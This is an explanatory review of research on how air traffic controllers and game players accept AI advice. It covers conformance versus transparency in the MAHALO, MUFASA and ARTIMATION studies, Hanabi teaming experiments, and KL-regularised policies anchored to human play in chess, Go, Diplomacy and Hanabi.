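The simulator study with Italian and Swedish controllers belonged to MAHALO, a European project whose name stands for Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation (ATM is air traffic management). The project asked whether a machine-learning system should match the controller's way of solving problems or make its own way understandable. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, set out the possibilities in a table, with a label for each combination and a remark that a controller might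 make about it:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid AI": it does a strange thing, and I don't understand why | "Peculiar AI": it does a strange thing, but I understand why |
| **High conformance** | "Confusing AI": it does the right thing, but I don't understand why | "Perfect AI": it does the right thing, and I understand why |

The table shows that designers can vary conformance and transparency independently, and that a strange solution with a good explanation is different from an unexplained one. But its bottom row equates "what I would have done" with "the right thing", while MAHALO's own definition, in *High-level questions*, describes conformance as an apparent match between human and machine strategies and does not mention quality. According to Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic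 Control*, the most conformant advice in the experiment was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, disguised by changing headings and call signs. Such a replay would conform equally well whether the earlier solution was good or poor.

Each cell of the table can contain both correct and incorrect advice. The system that copied a controller's mistake about the wind gives advice that counts as "perfect", and the controller would approve it. Move 37, as the commentators first saw it, belongs under "stupid", and a supervisor with a veto might well have rejected it. In the control room, approving a familiar mistake can bring two aircraft too close together, while refusing an odd but sound heading usually wastes some fuel or time.

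The omission also affects how to read the project's conclusions. Cocchioni and colleagues report that the "confusing" combination brought the greatest benefit, and conclude that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. If "right" means "what this controller would have done", that is a finding about what controllers readily accept. If it means "correct", the advice is hard to apply, because a controller deciding whether to accept a heading does not yet know whether it is correct. The researchers do warn that a system modelled on one controller may perform below the best available, and they recommend checking personalised advice against performance targets.

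### A rule-based and a learned partner in Hanabi

In 2021, Siu and colleagues used the cooperative card game Hanabi to test whether people care enough about results to forgive a strange partner that scores well. They paired 29 adults with two programs. SmartBot follows hand-written rules and had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent. The other-play agent is learned, with a training method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular.

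Each person played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. After every game, players completed a questionnaire in which they rated twelve statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but this does not prove that the agents were equally good. Individual results varied a lot, and four of the five people whose totals differed most between the two did better with other-play. On average, though, the players favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent they preferred, trusted and understood, which understood them, which was the better player, which was more reliable and which had the better grasp of the game. They were split only on mental workload, where some found other-play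 undemanding because they had given up on it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one player said after it ignored several hints.

Three people reached 24 of the possible 25 points in a game with other-play. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with other-play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest available answer in favour of SmartBot.

It is hard to tell from the answers which of the four complaints was behind this. Players rated SmartBot the better Hanabi player, although there was no sign of this in the scores, so a general irritation may have affected every answer. A partner that ignores hints may also provoke all four complaints at once. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers work, reported in an article that one player got a headache from the learned agent's bad play. Another player called the rule-based agent "dumb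 but workable" and thought the learned one knew the rules but did not play like a member of a team. The laboratory also wrote that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent, but the paper's tests of average preference cannot support so strong a claim.

The nineteen players who rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale judged other-play more harshly than the remaining ten did on teamwork, comfort, and how well player and agent understood each other. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising typical situations, and that they cannot use this skill with a partner whose moves fit no known pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

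### Eight agents and 241 players

A study of one learned agent cannot show whether people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used eight agents and 241 people. Three agents followed rules: SmartBot, a weaker program called HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which makes any legal move. The other five came from reinforcement learning. One used other-play, one used Any-Play, which rewards diversity in training, and three used versions of off-belief learning, which first teaches an agent to take its partner's moves literally.

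Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game of each set did not count. They earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a financial reason to like a high-scoring partner. After each set they rated their partner, and the researchers added six of the answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Those answers covered teamwork, how well the player and agent understood each other, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in future. Players could also press a button at any time to mark the partner's last move as questionable.

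The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based programs, so people evidently do not object to a policy just because it is learned. SmartBot and other-play received similar ratings in 2025, whereas SmartBot had been rated clearly higher in 2021. The players' experience may explain the difference. In 2021, experienced players disliked other-play, while novices rated the two agents similarly. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 players rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more.

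The researchers wanted to know whether designers could predict such ratings without involving people. They had every pair of agents play 125 games together, measured how each agent behaved, and correlated these measurements with the human ratings. For comparison, they did the same with the scores that people and agents had achieved together. Some of the results:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Without RandomBot |
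|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action depends on the other's last one | 0.52 (curved fit) | 0.33 (curved fit) |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
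| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |

RandomBot is so bad that it can create a correlation almost by itself, so the right-hand column is more informative. In that column, the correlation between a person's score with an agent and the rating is 0.20. A straight line through the data therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation (0.20 squared). Players tended to like partners they scored well with, but they could also score well with a partner they disliked or badly with one they liked.

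Siu and colleagues conclude that several measures taken from games between agents predict human ratings at least as well as the human score does. This conclusion is less secure than the 241 participants might suggest, because each measure has only one value per agent. Without RandomBot, the correlations rest on seven agents, three of them versions of the same method. Anything that sets the off-belief agents apart from the others will correlate with being liked, whether or not players noticed it. The weak link between score and rating does not have this problem, because the researchers compared each player's rating with the results of that player's own games.

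### Moves that look irrational

The most interesting possible cause is what game theorists call a *dominated* move, one that is worse than some other available move whatever the other player does. The researchers looked at two moves that a person can recognise as bad within a single turn: discarding a card the agent knows it could play, and playing a card it knows will fail. They estimate that when an agent discards playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating tends to be nine points lower, about a quarter of the scale.

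That figure extrapolates beyond the data. Apart from RandomBot, no agent made this move more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, so an increase of one percentage point is twice the range that the researchers observed. Over that range, their line falls by about four and a half points, and this is only a correlation among seven agents. Oddly, agents that play a hopeless card more often get higher ratings, but only when RandomBot is included, because it loses too quickly to learn that its cards are unplayable.

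The button gives more direct evidence. In 43 per cent of the plays that players marked as questionable, the card was certain to fail given the information the agent had, although agents rarely made such plays in games among themselves. In 13 per cent of the marked discards, the agent threw away a card that was certain to be playable given that information. Obvious blunders like these therefore drew far more than their share of objections, but most objections were to other moves. Some of those moves may have broken a convention that the player took for granted.

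A move can look dominated and still be good. Siu and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 and note that an agent might choose moves that pay off only after more turns than a person can foresee. They suggest that designers should either train such moves out of a cooperative agent or explain them to its partners in advance. Training them out would protect the partner's trust, but it would also remove any discoveries among them. Filtering out only the moves that are bad however the game continues is much safer, because those moves are real mistakes.

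### From card players to professional supervisors

Hanabi allows so little communication that players can judge a partner by almost nothing but its moves. This makes the game useful for isolating reactions to behaviour, but unlike a control room, where people can look at a display, ask a colleague or call the pilot. Some of what players liked may also be undesirable elsewhere. Siu and colleagues note that a varied partner suits Hanabi, whereas people doing a manufacturing task might want one that does the same thing every time. A controller would probably also want the same advice for the same conflict. The researchers doubt that there is a general-purpose formula for a likeable partner, because they could not find a strong predictor even in so narrow a game.

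The players' inexperience could bias the results in either direction. Participants in both studies played only three or four games with each agent, whereas an air traffic controller might work with the same system for years, and some of the strangeness would wear off. On the other hand, the experienced players in the 2021 study were more negative. Siu told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that this worries him, because the first users of such systems are likely to be specialists with decades of practice. The evidence for an expert bias comes from nineteen people who called themselves experienced at a card game, which is enough to justify testing systems on professionals but not much more. Neither study included a human partner for comparison, so some of the irritation may be what people feel with any Hanabi partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) could separate that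 irritation from a reaction to AI, because its 94 participants each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

A good score does not guarantee that people will want to work with a system, even when they earn money for points. This conclusion carries over to other settings more easily because a single clear case is enough to support it. An operator who buys an advisory tool because it performed well in simulation may find that the controllers ignore it.

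Liking a partner is different from being able to supervise it. A Hanabi player has to accept whatever the partner does, whereas a supervisor can refuse. The questionable-move button came closest to a veto, but pressing it changed nothing in the game, and the researchers did not report how many of the marked moves turned out well. The ratings therefore do not indicate how often these players would have blocked a good move or let a bad one through.

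## Solving problems the supervisor's way, or explaining a different way

An air traffic controller may reject a sound heading suggested by an automated system because, in the words of *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, "I would solve this problem differently", or because the system gives no reason for it. Designers can address the first complaint by making the system solve conflicts as that controller would, which raises conformance. They can address the second by letting the system solve conflicts differently and show why, which raises transparency. Researchers have tested both remedies on air traffic controllers.

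### The case for each remedy

Over the past decades, air traffic controllers have rejected several decision aids or used them in ways the designers did not intend. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a prototype called CORA, whose designers collected controllers' strategies and offered about four solutions to each conflict, enough to suit most controllers. Those who tried it viewed it favourably overall, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for their preferred solution and sometimes doubted that a proposal would work. Preferences also varied by location, as controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft while those in Malmö tended to change their altitude.

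Westin concluded that designers should fit such systems to the individual. *Strategic conformance* covers both a system's solution and the reasoning that appears to lie behind it. The controller sees only the solution and can only infer the reasoning. If the system turns aircraft A behind aircraft B, a controller may assume the reason is that A is slower, even if speed played no part in the calculation. A controller who recognises a solution has less to work out and can respond faster. Air traffic control also has no agreed measure of the best solution (the shortest route is not always best), so the controller's own preference is a reasonable standard.

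The case for transparency starts from the limits of that standard, since a system that only repeats what controllers already do cannot improve on it. Westin and colleagues, who ran the MAHALO simulations in Italy and Sweden, argue that AI can only achieve its potential if its solutions sometimes differ from the ones people prefer, and they expected explanations to help most in those cases. For example, a controller who wanted to turn the other aircraft, not the one the system chose, might change his mind after seeing that a third aircraft blocks its path.

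### Sixteen controllers and their own solutions

The MUFASA project, part of the European programme to modernise air traffic management, tested conformance without building a system that could imitate controllers. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning recordings of these sessions into advice. In the fourth week, the same controllers came back and worked with what they believed was an automated assistant.

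Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but involved a different aircraft, or a different kind or direction of change. The researchers had disguised the scenarios by rotating the traffic and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

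They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. Westin reports that they accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. He also reports that they took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to respond to the others. They also rated their agreement with their own solutions higher. Based on these results, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) called strategic conformance "a potentially important construct" in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*.

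One controller's own solution could serve as another's unfamiliar one, so differences in quality should largely cancel out. They may not cancel completely, because the colleague's solution had to differ from the controller's own. A controller who solved a conflict in the usual way therefore always received an unusual alternative, which other controllers may sometimes have had good reason to avoid.

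The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily show that people thought the advice was good, because they may not have had time to look for problems with it.

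The briefing also limits what the experiment can show. Controllers knew that every piece of advice would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so they had no dangerous advice to catch. MUFASA is therefore good evidence that people prefer their own solutions when several would work, but it did not test whether they would also approve a mistake that looked familiar.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

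Controllers rejected replays of their own solutions about a quarter of the time. TU Delft's page for the follow-up project, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61 rejections in 256 replays, or 23.8 per cent. Westin's thesis reports 64, which matches the acceptance rate of 75.0 per cent.

The researchers considered three explanations. Controllers might distrust advice from a machine, or from anyone. The display might not have shown them enough to understand the advice. Or controllers might not solve the same problem consistently. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined all three in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), using much the same replay method with 14 Swedish controllers.

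To test for distrust of machines, researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a controller and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no room for the label to affect acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although it was the same advice. Some admitted accepting solutions they disagreed with. One controller reported having "no reason to distrust them".

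Nine trainees tested the display with two versions of a diagram that marks the headings leading to a conflict. The plainer version covered only the aircraft's current speed, and the richer one covered all the speeds it could fly. Trainees found the reasons for a solution easier to understand with the richer diagram, but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 replays of their own solutions and 12 of 18 replays of their colleagues' solutions, a difference far too small to confirm the earlier result.

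Trainees also tended to change speed more often with the richer diagram, although three people accounted for most of the increase. Westin points out that the replays came from sessions with the plainer diagram, so they may no longer have matched what the trainees would choose once they could see more options. This complicates the choice between the two remedies, because showing people more about a problem can change the solution they prefer, and a system that copies their old solution would then no longer match their preference.

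The evidence for inconsistency is stronger, but it depends on what counts as the same solution. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths. One day a controller turns A to pass behind B, and the next day turns B to pass in front of A. The instructions are different, but B crosses first both times.

Westin analysed 255 solutions from the sessions at Shannon in which controllers worked by hand. Each controller faced each of four conflicts four times, and counted as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched. In one conflict, 15 of the 16 controllers were consistent about which aircraft passed first, and all 15 chose the same one. Only nine were consistent about whether to give instructions to one aircraft or to both. Together, the 16 controllers used 20 different combinations of aircraft, type of change and direction. In another conflict, just one controller was consistent down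 to the direction of the change.

A replay copies all these details, including those a controller varies from day to day. In the follow-up, Westin and colleagues conclude that such variation could explain the rejections. The project may also have copied the wrong features, and advice based on which aircraft passes first might have done better. A more direct test would compare how often consistent and inconsistent controllers reject their own solutions.

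### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO replaced the replays with models. Thirty-four controllers took part. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller worked through every combination of three kinds of advice (personal, group and optimised) and three levels of explanation in two conflicts, making 18 runs. The aircraft met at an angle of 68 degrees in conflict A and 134 degrees in conflict B.

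The personal models were the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers built them from patterns in each controller's record, which held only six solutions to each of six conflicts. A few controllers were very consistent, for example always turning the same aircraft to the right and behind the other. Most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two. These controllers had hardly any habit to model, so their personal advice was a guess.

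The group model was the neural network trained on pooled solutions. Its Swedish version learned from 1,296 solutions, more than half of which (720) came from the Italian sessions.

The optimised model did not use controllers' solutions. The researchers gave it different options to choose from in Italy and Sweden. In Italy, its advice came about 20 seconds into the run and aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for more than ten nautical miles. The required minimum is five. What counted as optimal therefore depended heavily on the designers' choices before training.

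At the lowest level of explanation, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds ruled out by the presence of other aircraft. The highest level also stated in words which solution the system had chosen and what distance it was aiming for.

Controllers rated how far they agreed with each piece of advice:

| Conflict | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
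|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised higher than personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised higher than group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group higher than optimised |

The optimised advice did best in one case and worst in another. In the Italian conflict (first row), controllers preferred it even though it took no account of how they worked. But when they rated how closely each solution resembled their own, they also found the optimised advice *more* similar than the supposedly personal advice. In both Swedish conflicts, too, controllers agreed more with the advice that seemed more familiar. The Italian result is therefore better evidence of a problem with the personal models than of a problem with conformance.

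This reading is weakened by the fact that controllers gave both ratings during the same pause, so those who liked a solution may have been more inclined to call it similar. The changes they made to the advice are less open to this problem. In conflict A in Italy, they changed the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 miles when it was personal. In Sweden, the average change was larger for optimised advice (2.02 miles) than for personal advice (0.70 miles), although the differences between individual pairs of models were not significant there.

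Controllers seem to have cared most about distance. For each conflict, the researchers split each country's controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. In conflict B in Italy, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles.

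Each comparison involves only seven or nine people on each side, and there are 84 possible comparisons (seven measures, three levels of explanation, two conflicts and two countries). Eleven were significant at the 5 per cent level, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the eleven favoured the half whose habits were closer to the advice. The general pattern is probably real, but no single result is reliable on its own.

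### Whether explanation should raise acceptance

The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more explanation. They found no significant main effect, and responses tended to be worse with more explanation. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the advice responded equally well or better as the explanation increased. Those whose preference was further away generally agreed less and changed more, except in conflict B in Sweden.

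The likely reason is that the text gave controllers the number they needed to disagree. Suppose a controller who normally keeps aircraft seven miles apart sees a line suggesting a modest turn and accepts it because it looks reasonable. If the display also states that the turn is meant to keep them 10.5 miles apart, he can see that the detour is longer than he wants, and he reduces it.

This explanation failed as a way to get advice accepted, but Westin and colleagues argue that acceptance is the wrong goal. Explanation should make people more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice. Since what counts as good depends partly on the controller, designers should help the controller understand a solution well enough to decide whether it suits the situation, rather than try to raise acceptance across the board.

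A made-up example shows how far the two aims can diverge. Out of 100 pieces of advice, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a supervisor responds in one of three ways:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| Informative explanation | 64 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 66 |

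The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice from 70 to 90 per cent, so the supervisor is no better at telling them apart. The informative one lowers total acceptance but prevents most of the mistakes. An experimenter who measured only acceptance would choose the persuasive explanation.

Acceptance still matters, because a system that controllers ignore cannot help them. The 2015 follow-up describes a trap in which people will not use a system until they trust it, but come to trust it only by using it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that controllers have rejected valid solutions merely because these did not match their own strategy. A good explanation should make controllers more likely to accept valid advice, but an explanation that makes them more likely to accept all advice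 also lets more errors through. The follow-up cites research in which well-designed explanations concealed a system's errors.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of explanation apart only if they include some advice they know to be wrong. MUFASA and MAHALO did not deliberately do this, so it is unclear whether the Swedish controllers who cut the distance between aircraft were saving fuel or removing a sensible margin. MAHALO supports the claim that explanation helps people act on their preferences, but the experiment could not show whether it helps them make better decisions.

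The explanations in MAHALO were also rather limited. They covered what the advice aimed for, but not why that was better than what the controllers would have done. Westin and colleagues suggest that future systems should explain this.

### Richer explanations in ARTIMATION

ARTIMATION, another European project, gave controllers more information. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports its results. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work at control centres. They received advice from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and alters and recombines them over many rounds. It scored each set by the duration of any conflicts, the length of the paths and the number of turns.

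The researchers presented the solutions in three ways:

- The "black box" showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added the paths that the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and a last-chance solution in case the controller delayed.

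Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute, then drew the solution they wanted to use. In interviews afterwards, all 11 experts preferred the black box, saying it was simpler and quicker to use. Six of the students said they would want the black box in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

The additional material did not even make people feel better informed. Experts rated their understanding of how the advice came about at 4.0 out of 5 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, although these differences were not significant. The students' ratings fell in the same order. The two groups combined rated their understanding significantly higher with the black box than with the storyboard.

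Familiarity probably helped the black box, since it resembled tools the experts already used and they had little training with the others. It also showed the paths, the instructions and the closest approach, which is most of what a controller needs to check that a solution is safe. The study therefore compares a moderate amount of information with a large amount, and does not show that controllers want no information.

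In some of their objections, the experts said that they often share the burden among several flights so as not to penalise one too heavily, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. It did so because its scoring counted every change of direction and had no term for fairness between flights. None of the displays addressed this difference, and a map of the paths the algorithm had tried cannot settle a disagreement about what it should aim for. To do that, the display would have to show the algorithm's aim and the burden it placed on each flight.

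The students were more trusting than the experts, agreed with the advice more often and found all three displays more acceptable. But they also said more often that a different proposal made them doubt their own solution. Experts compared the system's solution with their own and expected evidence that it was sound. One said he would hesitate to accept a solution that was not his own, because he might be unable to recover quickly if it went wrong. The experts' reluctance may have been better for supervision. The study cannot settle this either, because it did not measure whether people accepted the right advice.

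Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a decision must be made very quickly, and using them in training, planning and reviews after the event. Cocchioni and colleagues, drawing on both ARTIMATION and MAHALO, also advise using transparency when time is not short, but they advise focusing it on cases where the human and the system differ. A controller may have only seconds to decide in such a case. One way to reconcile these recommendations is to explain the system's general approach in advance. If controllers learn in training that it tends to move as few aircraft as possible, they can recognise the reason for an unusual proposal without reading it on the screen.

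### What is lost by copying people

Personal advice is still possible, but the findings on consistency limit what it should copy. A designer who imitates every turn an operator makes will reproduce a good deal of chance variation. It is better to copy more stable preferences, such as how far apart to keep aircraft or which should pass first. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend personalising only the aspects in which the operator is consistent over time, and collecting data over a long period to identify them.

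Personal models are built because controllers work differently, but controllers also often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so each has to understand what the other is doing. In Westin's comparison with cruise control, every driver might like a car that brakes in his or her own style, but traffic would be easier to predict if all cars braked alike. Controllers' training deliberately makes their methods more uniform for the same reason. A system that handles the same conflict differently for each person may be easier for one supervisor to approve but harder for the next one to take over.

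The most serious objection is that a perfect copy of the controller produces no better solutions and repeats the controller's errors. Westin accepts that the solutions would not necessarily be better, but expects the system to save time and effort. The system could also copy the criteria by which a controller judges solutions and apply them more consistently than a person can. This might improve the results where the criteria are clear, but in conflict resolution, controllers find it difficult to say why they chose one solution over another.

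A system could also optimise within limits that the controller sets. Westin and colleagues suggest making the distance between aircraft adjustable, since it had the clearest influence on how controllers responded. The system could then look for the shortest detour that keeps aircraft the controller's preferred distance apart, whether six miles or eight. This would give up only the improvements that depend on a different distance, and it needs far less data than modelling everything the controller does.

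The 2015 follow-up makes a more ambitious proposal: a system whose solutions closely match the controller's at first, then diverge as trust develops. In time the system would act as a trainer, leading the controller towards better methods. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. It might well overcome controllers' initial reluctance, but their trust would rest on the wrong evidence. A controller who has accepted hundreds of familiar headings has learned that the system can imitate, which is no reason to trust it when its solutions start to differ. Westin's thesis warns that conformal systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. Designers who loosen the match should at least tell controllers when they do so, and give them a separate reason to think the new solutions are better.

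## Keeping a learned policy close to human behaviour

To keep a learned policy familiar, designers can first train an *anchor policy*, usually a neural network that imitates recorded human behaviour, and then search for a better policy while penalising departures from the anchor. The resulting policy can still depart from human practice, but only where the gain outweighs the penalty. The anchor is normally trained on many people's records, so it needs less data from each person than a model of one controller's style would.

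### The penalty and its solution

For a single decision, the usual aim is to maximise

Σ π(*a*) · *Q*(*a*) − λ · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, meaning the return expected after taking it. π(*a*) is the probability that the learned policy takes it, τ is the anchor policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the form that *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives, applied to actions, it is

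*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

The logarithm compares how often the policy takes an action with how often people do, and the sum averages this over the actions the policy takes. The result is zero if the policy takes every action exactly as often as people do, and large if it often does things that people rarely do.

To find the best policy, set the derivative of the whole expression with respect to each π(*a*) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one. This makes log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) equal to *Q*(*a*)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action, so

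π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

A large λ leaves the anchor almost unchanged, and a λ near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-value action. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an action with an anchor probability of exactly zero stays impossible, however valuable it is.

### What familiarity costs

Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the values of these actions are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. The strange third action is the best. The formula gives:

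| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected value | Expected value if the third action is really worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| λ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the policy would always take the third action and get a reward of 2.0. Staying close to human behaviour therefore reduces the reward by 0.91 at λ = 1, 0.45 at λ = 0.2 and 0.01 at λ = 0.1.

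λ works like an exchange rate between rarity and value. The first action is 70 times as common as the third, so the third needs an advantage of λ · log 70, or about 4.25λ, to become equally likely. Its actual advantage is 1.0, so the two are level at a λ of about 0.235. The switch is fairly sudden, and the compromise in the middle has a drawback of its own. At λ = 0.2 the policy spreads its choices over all three actions, which makes it harder to predict than either the people or the fully optimised policy. Designers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable action, but the system then jumps from the commonest action straight to the strangest as λ falls past 0.235, and never chooses the second.

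The last column assumes the value of 2.0 is a mistake, perhaps caused by a simulator fault. In that case, a weak penalty loses almost everything and a strong one almost nothing. The formula gives the same policy whether the value is a mistake or a discovery, so choosing λ means deciding how far to trust the estimated values when they conflict with human practice.

### Stronger and more human-like at once

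The example implies that every gain in value takes the policy further from the anchor. The policy can still move closer to how people actually behave, because the anchor is only a model of people and may be a poor one. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports this result in several games. Its method for games with hidden information or simultaneous moves is called piKL.

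In chess, the researchers used Maia, a set of networks that imitate players on the website Lichess. Maia picks a move without looking ahead, and its strongest version plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates. The researchers added a search that explores possible continuations. This search has a similar built-in penalty, because it favours moves to which the imitating network gives a high probability. With the best setting, the program predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves of players rated about 1900, compared with 53.2 per cent for Maia alone. In Go, prediction of professional moves rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Many of the same settings also made the program stronger, and some won more than 90 per cent of games against the original network. When the researchers weakened the penalty too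 far, the program predicted human moves less accurately than imitation alone.

This is probably because people plan ahead. A network that copies their moves without planning misses some of the moves that planning produces, especially those of stronger players. Adding a little search lets the network find them.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. They need allies to win, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. Jacob and colleagues put one piKL player among six copies of the imitating network, where equal play would earn 14.3 per cent of the points. At λ = 0.1, piKL scored 21.1 per cent and predicted human orders about as well as the imitating network. With a milder penalty (λ = 0.001), it scored 52.7 per cent, against about 46 per cent for similar searches with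 no penalty, and still predicted human orders better than they did. Its advantage over them was much smaller in a mixed pool of programs (32.9 against 31.3 per cent), which suggests that it depends on having human-like players in the game.

Hanabi shows the whole range. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitator on about 236,000 online games, then had both players search with different penalties:

| Penalty | Human moves predicted | Average score out of 25 |
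|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi's rewards run up to 25 points. At λ = 10, the program predicted people about as well as the imitator and scored 15.2. The imitator scored badly because it sometimes chose unlikely actions and had learned from records that included bad moves. A team that makes three failed plays loses all its points, so the search gives such mistakes a very low value and avoids them even under a heavy penalty for departing from the imitator, while keeping most human signalling conventions.

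The gain in familiarity from the penalty is much clearer than any gain in the strength of the search itself. Without the penalty, the program reached unfamiliar situations in which its estimates of the hidden cards were probably worse. An unpenalised search that calculated those cards exactly and always took its best move scored 23.5, close to the best penalised result of 23.7.

### Why a human starting point is not enough

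The simpler plan of starting from the imitating network and letting self-play improve it does not keep a policy compatible with people, as the earlier Hanabi results suggested. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared three agents over the course of training. One started from random play, one started from human imitation, and one, called Diplodocus, was penalised throughout for moving away from a fixed human anchor.

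Both agents trained without the penalty moved away from human play during training. Against a varied set of programs, the one that started from imitation scored 15 per cent and the one that started from random play scored 13 per cent, so the human start gained little. Two versions of Diplodocus, which was trained with the penalty, scored 28 and 29 per cent. Unlike the starting point, the penalty affects every update.

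The researchers then entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, whose identity was hidden. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. An agent trained purely by self-play, starting from random play, averaged 13 per cent, and one trained to best respond to an imitation of people averaged 23. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the gap between this last agent and Diplodocus could be chance, but the self-play agent clearly did worse than Diplodocus.

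When Diplodocus plans, it models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, but it chooses its own move with a very small penalty for departing from those habits (λ is usually 0.0001). Much of its success may therefore come from predicting people well rather than from behaving like them. This is useful in a partner, but it gives a supervisor less reassurance than the term "human-regularised" implies.

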